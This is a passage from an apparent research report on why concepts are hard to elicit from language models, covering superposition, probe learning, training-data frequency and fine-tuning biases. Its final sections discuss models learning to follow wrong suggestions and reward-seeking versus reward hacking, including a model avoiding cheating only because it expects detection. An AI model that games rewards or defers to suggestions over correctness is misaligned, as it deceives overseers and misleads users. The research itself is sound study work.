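| Concepts 1 and 3 present | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only concept 1 is present, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero removes all the interference. When concepts 1 and 3 are both present, their directions largely cancel, and the strongest readout is for concept 2, which is absent. If each concept independently appears in 10% of inputs, this pair appears in 1% of them. At 1% each, the pair appears in one input in 10,000, and the error barely affects the network's average performance.

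This is why rare and unimportant concepts tend to share dimensions. In the experiments, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions the longest. Sharing may be a problem for someone trying to elicit a rare concept, because the test cases may be the ones in which several concepts occur together.

A concept can also have a direction without being easy to read along it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate claims and finds a measurable gap between what linear and nonlinear methods can recover. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if a single linear map must work for every combination of concepts, the number of dimensions it needs grows almost with the square of the number of concepts present at once. Nonlinear methods that exploit the concepts'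 rarity can work with fewer dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks. Some indirect evidence has appeared since then. The review describes a geometric argument that a model's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its number of dimensions. Language models fit this pattern, but researchers have not yet established the mechanism.

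### Why variance matters

Even without interference, some directions take longer to learn than others. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe by gradient descent on the squared error. Choose axes along which the activations, with their averages subtracted, are uncorrelated, and let λ be the variance of the activations along one of them. Let e be the gap between the probe's current weight on that axis and the best weight. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient along the axis is λe. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the gap to

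e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e

and after t steps the gap is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its original size. Halving it takes ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1, that is about 1.4 steps for a variance of 4 and about 173 steps for a variance of 0.04. A wrong weight on a low-variance axis barely changes the probe's output, so the loss gives only a weak signal for correcting it.

Raising the learning rate η helps only up to 0.5. Above that, each step along the axis with variance 4 overshoots so far that the gap grows, and training diverges. Even at 0.5, the gap along the low-variance axis takes about 34 steps to halve.

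Variance affects the number of labels needed as well as the number of steps. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, analysed a family of methods that includes linear regression. On average, P labels recover a fraction

λP / (λP + κ)

of the correct weight along an axis of variance λ. The number κ depends on the whole set of variances, on P and on any penalty for large weights, but it is the same for every axis. If there are enough labels to recover half the weight along an axis of variance 4, the same labels recover only about 1% along an axis of variance 0.04.

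So a concept needs few labels if it lies mostly along the leading axes, those with the highest variance. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment and measure it by the share of the target that lies along the first few axes. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the set of variances was nearly the same for telling 0 from 1 as for telling 8 from 9. But telling 0 from 1 lay more along the leading axes, and its error fell faster with more examples.

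Dividing each axis by its standard deviation would make the variances equal, and the model's output probabilities do not determine the scale of the final vectors anyway. But the division would also magnify any noise on the low-variance axes, and a handful of labels is too few to identify which of several thousand axes to trust. With unlimited clean labels and enough training, variance would no longer matter.

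### What determines a concept's variance

A model can give much more variance to one concept than to another it relies on equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two equally important features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and the hard one for about 5%, according to the follow-up *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

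When the researchers kept only the two leading axes of that layer, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four axes. The network still used its weak representation of the hard feature. Pushing the activations along that feature's direction flipped the network's answers about it without affecting those about the easy feature, and this took a smaller push than flipping the answers about the easy feature. A model can therefore use a concept that accounts for little of the variance in its activations.

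Learning order explains part of the difference, since networks usually learn simple features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. For example, it can build "exactly one of X and Y" from "X or Y" and "not both", or from "X without Y" and "Y without X". A network that mixes these methods spreads the feature over several patterns of activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

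Other influences on how much variance a feature receives have just as little to do with its importance. Features present in 10% of the training examples received less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50% (the next section covers frequency in detail). In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the number of possible answers also mattered. Near the output, the identity of the noun in a given role took up much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. If pretrained models behave similarly, a yes/no judgement could take up less variance than a choice among many words, however important the judgement is.

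Some of these preferences exist before any training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a linear readout could recover colour perfectly from untrained image networks, shape less well and texture least. They then trained networks on labels that two of these features predicted equally well. After training, colour was still easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. Sometimes a feature that predicted the labels perfectly was harder to read after training than before.

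The simplest feature doesn't always get the most variance, however. In one set of image experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, shape accounted for the most variance in a ResNet, a common type of network, although colour was easier and the network learned it first. Most of these experiments used small networks trained on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a large language model. If early learning does raise variance there, it may favour some concepts relevant to values. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence from probes on partly trained models that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in pretraining.

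### Concepts without a single direction

In the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, every concept a model uses has its own direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful.

Word pairs cannot define a direction for a concept such as "animal", which has no natural opposite as "male" has in "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the definition to such concepts. It represents "is an animal" as a vector and a set of categories as a polytope, a many-cornered solid, and reports supporting evidence from over 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these shapes appear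 practically everywhere, even where they should not under the theory. If so, finding them is weak evidence about the concepts.

Other concepts take up several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another, and that some models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 also has the circles but fails at these questions. A linear probe confined to the plane of the circle could still pick out Monday, because a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest. But it could not pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because no straight line separates them from Tuesday and Thursday.

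Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found mainly in Llama-3.1-8B that the circle contains seven separate states, rather than a continuum where points between Monday and Tuesday stand for Monday evening or uncertainty about the day. When they moved an early activation around the circle at a steady rate, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, similar to the effect of irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy", whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The time of day had its own direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the circle. Pushing the activation along the part of that direction outside the plane moved the model's predicted hour by one to two hours, while pushing it around the circle had almost no effect.

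Some networks store concepts by size instead of direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes an "onion" code, in which a network keeps several items in the same few dimensions at different orders of magnitude. For example, the number 7.03 can hold both a 7 and a 3. One can read the 7 directly, but must subtract it to read the 3 clearly. No single direction isolates one item, because every direction contains all of them. The finding shows that such codes are possible, but it comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, and current language models may not use them.

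Finally, some concepts have no direction until the model has computed them. Suppose two yes/no concepts X and Y each have a perfect direction, and the activation is just the sum of the directions for whichever are present. For any linear readout s,

s(both) + s(neither) = s(X only) + s(Y only)

A probe for "exactly one of X and Y" would need both scores on the right to be above its threshold and both scores on the left to be below it, which the equation makes impossible however many labels the probe is trained on. A layer with a nonlinear function can compute the combination and write it along a new direction, where a linear probe can find it. This is one way a concept such as the validity of an inference can become readable in the later layers after being unreadable in the early ones. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a concept that takes more successive steps to compute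 than those layers can perform will have no direction in any of them until the model has worked out part of the answer in writing.

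## How often a concept must appear in the training data

A concept can also be hard to elicit because it rarely appeared in the training data. Researchers first saw this in models' answers. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues reported that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their pretraining data. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models are worse at recalling a fact when few pretraining documents cover it. A few facts appear in a vast number of documents, but a great many, called the "long tail", appear in very few.

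The amount of text a model needs also depends on the kind of concept. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. About 10 million words produced 90% of the improvement in reading out syntax, such as parts of speech. Reading out features of meaning, such as who did what to whom, was still improving slightly after 100 million. Scores on a commonsense test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, improved significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion. Most of the drop in Voita and Titov's description length also came within the first 100 million words.

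These results don't separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. Models needed under 10 million words to learn subject-verb agreement, which occurs in most sentences and usually spans a few words. They needed up to 100 million to learn the structure of questions such as "What did she say he bought?", which is rarer and spans more of the sentence. Even the model trained on 30 billion words never properly learned that "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is good English and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is not.

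These figures are totals for a whole corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) addresses how often a particular concept must appear by comparing counts of individual terms with the structure of the trained model's representations.

### A relation as one linear map

"Is about France" can have a direction of its own. The relation between a country and its capital can't, because it has to turn each country into a different city. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Hernandez and colleagues, showed that a single linear map can do this for some relations. Let s be the activation vector for "France" at a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts "Paris". Then

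o ≈ W s + b

with the same matrix W and the same vector b for every country. This is a linear relational embedding.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, W has more than 16 million entries, far too many to fit to a handful of examples. The method gets them from the model's own computation:

1. Give the model a prompt with a few solved examples, followed by a country without its capital, and record s and o.
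2. Work out how fast each entry of o changes as each entry of s changes. These rates form a matrix J, the Jacobian.
3. Repeat this for eight countries. W is the average of the eight matrices, and b is the average of o − J s.
4. For a new country, compute W s + b and see which token it makes most probable.

This is the tangent-line approximation from school calculus, with vectors in place of numbers. If the computation from s to o is strongly curved, the tangents at the eight countries will differ, and their average will predict o badly for a ninth country.

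A map's faithfulness is how often it predicts the same token as the model. Its causality score tests whether changing what the map reads also changes the model's answer. Suppose the model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet. To turn the answer into "guitar", the researcher runs the map backwards:

s′ = s + W⁺(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The researcher then puts s′ in place of s and lets the model finish. Causality is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended. Merullo and colleagues mostly rely on this score, because faithfulness can be high for an uninteresting reason. Early in training, a model may give the same answer for nearly every subject, and a map that ignores s altogether would reproduce that.

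### Thresholds

Merullo and colleagues studied two dozen factual relations, such as a company's headquarters or a person's mother, in three models. Two were OLMo models, whose developers publish enough for others to reconstruct the training batches exactly. The researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They could count, for example, how many times "France" and "Paris" had appeared together by any point in training. For the third model, GPT-J, they had to count across whole documents, but the two methods agreed almost perfectly where they could be compared.

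Causality correlated with the average number of co-occurrences of subject and object at r = 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. So how often "France" appears with "Paris" in the training data seems to matter more than how often "France" appears overall.

Average causality exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues consider nearly perfectly linear, once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The timing of the co-occurrences made no difference. At the first OLMo checkpoint they tested, after only 41 billion tokens (about 2% of the total), relations that had already passed the threshold had good linear maps. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this.

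The thresholds are averages over a relation, so they don't show how often a single fact must appear. If one pair out of ten appears 10,000 times and the other nine never appear, the average is still 1,000. Individual facts vary a lot. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times during a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps, so passing the threshold is closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one.

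The link is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use the quality of the maps to predict how often an object's name appeared in the training data, to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. A predictor fitted only on OLMo came that close for GPT-J 65% of the time, compared with 42% for one that used the model's probabilities and accuracy instead. The map-based predictions could still be far off. For the star Arcturus, they overestimated the frequency of the constellation Boötes 346-fold.

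Frequency also affects which concepts researchers can find with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, which it picks from a long list. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Concepts that were common in text were more likely to have a direction on the list. Longer lists included rarer concepts, so how common a concept had to be depended partly on the size of the autoencoder. The longest list covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, but Claude could name them all, so the model knew about boroughs that had no direction on the list.

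### What the correlation leaves open

The study by Merullo and colleagues is correlational because retraining the models on altered data would have cost too much. It therefore does not show that adding co-occurrences would improve a map. It also mostly covers facts. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42. One possible reason is that a model can learn what a historian does from text that never contains the phrase "researching history", which was one of the terms counted. The method cannot be applied to a concept such as fairness, which has no pair of words to count.

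Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a weaker correlation in a newer model. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was 0.46. This doesn't contradict the earlier 0.82, which was for causality instead of faithfulness and used a different correlation coefficient, but it suggests that the link depends on how it is measured.

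They found that what a name brings to mind predicts faithfulness better. They gave the model only the words "France is known for" and used Jacobians from other countries to estimate which tokens the activations for "France" were pushing it towards. Then they checked how high the model's answer to the relation ranked among those tokens. The ranking uses no information about the relation, yet it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in the six other models they tested. The map for country and capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for person and father 7.5%. A capital is among the first things a country's name brings to mind, whereas few people are known for their fathers. Frequency could still be the underlying cause, since a name probably brings to mind whatever often appears with it.

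Rohweder and colleagues also noticed that some relations have good maps because they have few possible answers. A map from first names to genders, for example, only has to choose between two. The test scores only the first token, and for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University". A high score on that relation is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's university can be read from the activations.

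### The stars

A model can recall a rare relation accurately without having a good linear map for it. This would be unexpected if frequency produced linear maps and models recalled facts through them. In OLMo-7B's training data, stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and causality was 44%, as expected for a rare relation. Yet with five examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. Products and the companies that make them, another rare relation, showed a similar gap between causality and accuracy.

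A model can give the right answer when prompted even if no single linear map captures how it computes that answer. The map's causality can also be higher than the model's accuracy. At one point in training, the map from foods to their countries had a causality of 65%, while the model's accuracy was 42%. By the end of training, the two scores differed by 11 points on average across relations.

The star names may explain part of the exception. The dataset includes names such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B associated this name most strongly with "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. A model given five solved examples could work out that the last three letters are an abbreviation and expand them. It could then answer correctly about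 stars it has barely encountered, even if each star's own activations contained little about the constellation for a map to extract. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the 84% partly reflects skill at expanding abbreviations, and the stars are weaker evidence that the model stores rare facts in some nonlinear form.

### Stored but not extractable

Even a very large number of appearances can be useless if the text is always the same. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

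With one fixed biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, at 33%. A larger model that had gone through every biography 1,350 times did no better. With five biographies per person, each with new wording and a new sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone gave 41%, and putting the same sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

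In a model trained on fixed biographies, a linear probe could not find a person's employer in the activations just after the name. Its accuracy stayed around 2% until the word immediately before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the name together with the birth date, the university and the other details that always came first, so it failed on questions that supplied only the name. When the sentences came in varying order during training, only the name reliably preceded the employer, and the probe was nearly perfect just after the name. In this report's terms, the fixed biographies left the facts present in the model but not accessible from the name.

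Fine-tuning could not fix this, but mixing questions about half the people into the pretraining data helped. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person.

These thresholds may partly reflect the variety of sentences a concept appears in, because a pair of names that has appeared together 1,000 times on the internet has probably done so in hundreds of different sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes are good evidence, at least for small models and artificial text, against Merullo and colleagues' speculation that the way text presents a fact has little effect on the linear map. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) used more realistic material, further training language models on scientific papers, legal opinions and medical cases that they had not seen before. The models learned more from texts that approached the same knowledge from different conceptual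 angles than from texts that differed only in wording.

### Changing the data on purpose

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated variety from frequency in *Facts in Stats*. They trained tiny transformers on sequences that each contained one of 100 "facts", a pair of tokens that belong together, within one of ten kinds of background. Every fact appeared about equally often, but the number of backgrounds it appeared in ranged from one to nine. All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar backgrounds. In new backgrounds, models trained with little variety usually failed, and longer training did not help.

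Behnia and colleagues tested whether low-variety training data harmed a model's activations or its output layer. They froze a model trained on low-variety data and retrained only its output layer on varied data. Recall barely improved, so the fault was in the activations. They then froze a model trained on high-variety data and retrained its output layer on low-variety data, and it generalised perfectly. Good representations can therefore make up for poor examples later on, but the reverse is difficult. Variety also slowed learning, and an intermediate amount gave the best results after 3,000 training steps. Variety mattered much less when the facts always appeared at the same position in the sequence, which made them easy to spot.

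*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports that recall does not rise smoothly with frequency when models train on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. Accuracy began to rise only when the share passed 30%.

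They explain this by the model's limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits, and its loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text lowers that loss by about αA/M^(α+1). A bit spent on a fact that makes up a share f of the training data lowers the overall loss by f. As long as the facts are a small part of the data, storing one is worthwhile only if

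f > αA / M^(α+1)

Below this share, a model makes the best use of its capacity by not learning the fact, however long it trains. Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already learned the most useful regularities of web text. In experiments, the threshold fell with model size M as M^-1.15, close to the M^-1.28 that the theory predicted. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

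Deleting data can therefore increase how much a model learns. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of the people in one dataset but gave biographies the same share of training, each remaining person appeared more often. Accuracy over all the original people rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy was still near zero.

In these experiments, a fact's share of the data matters, but in those of Merullo and colleagues, the number of co-occurrences seemed to matter instead. A thousand co-occurrences were enough in OLMo-7B whether they came in the first 2% of training or were spread over all of it, although their share of the data was about fifty times smaller in the second case. The difference between the studies is most likely due to model size. OLMo-7B has a hundred times as many parameters as the model that failed after 3,000 exposures, so it may have had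 room for all the relations in the study.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) came closer to realistic conditions. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, they tested its knowledge of made-up entities every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often texts about those entities appeared so that learning stayed on a planned course. The texts took up about 0.01% of the training data, and the finished model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. Frequency also matters after pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on updated facts and found that an entity's frequency was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned the update. Even facts about frequent entities tended to fade after a few passes through the data.

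None of these experiments directly tests the thresholds for linear maps, because the ones that changed frequency measured recall, and Behnia and colleagues measured representations but kept frequency constant. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does show that the make-up of the data can change the way a model solves a task as well as its performance. In its controlled experiments on comparing entities, the data determined which of three phases of learning appeared and when. Models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text went through the same phases.

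### Borrowing from more frequent concepts

A rare concept may need less text of its own if the model also learns it from text about related concepts. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's linear map to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps also worked for related relations. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a food to its country both seemed to extract the country that something belongs to. They also compressed 47 maps, containing 788 million numbers in total, into fewer than a million numbers, and the compressed maps were more accurate than the originals. If relations share this much, counting the co-occurrences for one relation understates how much relevant text the model was trained on.

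Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect between people. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probes showed that the model also tied these people's details more directly to their names. But the extra text had to resemble the biographies. When the researchers used general text from Wikipedia and books instead, the model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the people.

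## Which of several fitting concepts fine-tuning adopts

Even when a model represents the intended concept well, fine-tuning may teach it to use a different one, because any finite set of examples fits more than one concept. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found an example in BERT, an early language model from Google, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The model classified "The judge followed the lawyer" as implied by "The lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences share all their words.

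This shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples with that kind of word overlap and the wrong answer for the other 10%. BERT also had the information to do better, since probes could recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. To explain why fine-tuning would favour a worse concept when a better one was available, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the outcome depends on how easily the model can extract each concept and on how many training examples tell the two apart.

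### Extractability and evidence

In their terms, the target is the concept that determines the label, such as whether the second sentence really follows from the first. A spurious feature is another concept, such as shared words, that usually accompanies the target in the training data but does not determine the label. In their experiments, most training examples have both features or neither. The remaining examples have the spurious feature without the target, and their share of the training data is called the spurious-only rate. Only these examples discourage a model from relying on the spurious feature, because a model that does so gets them all wrong.

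They measure extractability by description length, where fewer bits mean an easier feature. Relative extractability is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target, so a value above 1 means the target is easier. Unlike Voita and Titov, they let all the model's weights change while it learns the feature. Their measure therefore captures how quickly the whole model learns a feature when no other feature competes with it, which differs slightly from how readable the feature is from frozen activations.

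They first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the target feature varied in difficulty.

| Target | Target's description length (kilobits) | Rival's description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| It has the same number twice in a row | 242.20 | 0.37 |
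| Its first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

Sending these 200,000 labels uncompressed would take 200 kilobits. The two hardest targets required more than that because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes on the later ones.

When the target was the presence of a 1, a spurious-only rate of 0.1% (200 of 200,000 examples) was enough for the network to make no errors on any kind of test sequence. When the target was that the first and last numbers are equal, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples had a 2 without the target. All the networks eventually did well on sequences with both features, but those trained on the harder targets failed on sequences with only the target, which never occurred in training.

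### How an easy concept blocks a hard one

A linear probe with two inputs shows how extractability and evidence combine. Suppose the target and its rival each have their own activation axis. The activation along an axis is +√λ if the feature is present and −√λ if it is absent, with λ = 4 for the rival and λ = 0.04 for the target. The label is +1 if the target is present and −1 otherwise. The probe's weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate η of 0.1. Let r and c be the contributions of the rival and the target to the output when present, so the output is r + c when both are present and r − c when only the rival is.

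If the two features always agree, they receive the same error signal, each scaled by its own λ. The rival therefore ends up contributing 100 times as much as the target, about 0.99 against 0.01. On an input with only the rival, the output is 0.98, a wrong answer with high confidence. Longer training doesn't change this, because the probe already fits the training data perfectly and there is no error left to correct.

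Now let p be the spurious-only rate. The rival quickly fits as much of the labels as it can, and only the target can remove the remaining error. From then on, each training step multiplies the target's distance from its ideal contribution of 1 by about

1 − 4p(1 − p)ηλ

where λ is the target's 0.04. For small p, ten times as many telling examples speed up learning about as much as a target with ten times the variance. At p = 1%, the probe needs about 4,300 steps before it labels inputs with only the rival correctly, and at p = 10%, about 400. If the two features have the same λ, they contribute equally when p is zero, so even a few telling examples tip the balance. This resembles what happened when the target was the presence of a 1.

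Real networks also change their activations during fine-tuning, which could strengthen a weak target. The calculation shows only how a learner can adopt an easy concept instead of a hard one, even though the examples favour the hard concept and the learner can represent it perfectly.

### Twenty sets of English sentences

To test the idea on pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of English sentences and fine-tuned models to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. In one dataset, the target feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the rival was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical and leaves only the rival feature. Other rivals included sentence length, tense and whether particular words appeared.

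Each training set had 2,000 examples. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the lowest spurious-only rate at which the model's F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) exceeded 0.99. Models tended to need fewer spurious-only examples when the target was easier relative to its rival, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models adopted it even if the two features always occurred together, so that the training data favoured neither.

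The rival's difficulty seems to have mattered more than the target's. For BERT, the evidence needed correlated at 0.44 with the target's description length and at −0.71 with the rival's. For RoBERTa, the rival's description length alone predicted the outcome about as well as the ratio did. A developer who checks only whether a model represents the intended concept may therefore miss the more important factor, which is how easy the rival is.

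Lovering and colleagues also found that relative extractability correlated with the average test score at between 0.57 and 0.83 for the four pretrained models, but at only 0.14 for a network that started from simple word vectors. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even without a rival, so its low correlation is weak evidence about whether a network adopts the target or a rival.

They suggest that a model encodes a concept well enough only if the concept is as available to the model as the surface features of the text. By this demanding standard, a probe that finds grammatical roles with 90% accuracy is not enough if the model can detect word overlap much sooner.

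The study did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, because the researchers didn't change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning to see whether the outcome changed. The result is also less surprising because they measured extractability by how quickly the whole model learns each feature alone, so they used two easy-to-run training experiments to predict a third. That prediction is still useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence about whether linear probes on frozen activations would predict the same thing.

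### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Developers train current models with reinforcement learning as well as labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule or another model rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on GPT-2. The model had to continue film reviews, and it earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained the target and for a negative one if it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the rival was the word "review" in front of the rating.

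The results were similar. GPT-2 needed no telling examples for the easiest target, but it needed spurious-only rates of 1%, 5% and 50% for three progressively harder ones. These examples did not always teach the intended concept, though, and in most tasks the model still did badly on prompts that contained only the target. For the hardest target, a spurious-only rate of 50% stopped GPT-2 relying on the rival, but its reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative continuations whatever the prompt. They also discarded runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only the more successful runs of a small model.

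Reinforcement learning may often favor simple solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies that miss much of the available reward to complex policies that miss less. It confirms this in a grid world, where performance improved in sudden steps as the policy became more complex.

### Why traits spread

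A trait can also spread although the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For any trait that one can judge from the prompt and response alone, the change in its average level T is

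ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

For a trait that is either present or absent, and present in a share q of responses, this becomes

ΔT = q(1 − q)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average of ω over responses with the trait and ω₀ the average over those without it. The trait spreads whenever responses that have it gain more probability than the others, even if something else about them earned the reward. Biologists see the same thing in animals, where selection for one feature carries along others that tend to occur with it.

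The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for a trait in half of all responses and about 0.01 for a trait in one response in a hundred, so the common trait spreads about 25 times faster for the same difference between ω₁ and ω₀. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" tendency. Pretraining can therefore help determine which of two equally rewarded traits fine-tuning adopts by making one of them common from the start.

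Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In each prompt, they told the model that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. To see whether the model followed suggestions, they gave it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and measured how much its answers shifted with the suggestions.

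Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The changes calculated from the Price equation closely matched the measured ones. Even at a hint accuracy of 50%, when half the training prompts contradicted the rule "choose the suggested option", the model adopted it. Relative extractability would predict this, because copying a letter is much easier for a small model than computing (36 + 22) × 6. A rough calculation also shows that following the rule improves accuracy early in training. If a model guesses at random among four options, its answer is right 50% of the time when it matches the suggestion and only about 17% of the time when it doesn't.

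Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at four organisations, pursues the same question in larger systems. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The aim is to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards.

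A model trained to do what the user intends might instead learn to work out what will score well and do that. This rival concept could fit the training data in every task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this motive reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. For example, a model that could cheat on a programming test may refrain because it expects the grader to notice. It is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks exactly as intended. As long as the reward reflects what the designers want, both motives fit every training example.

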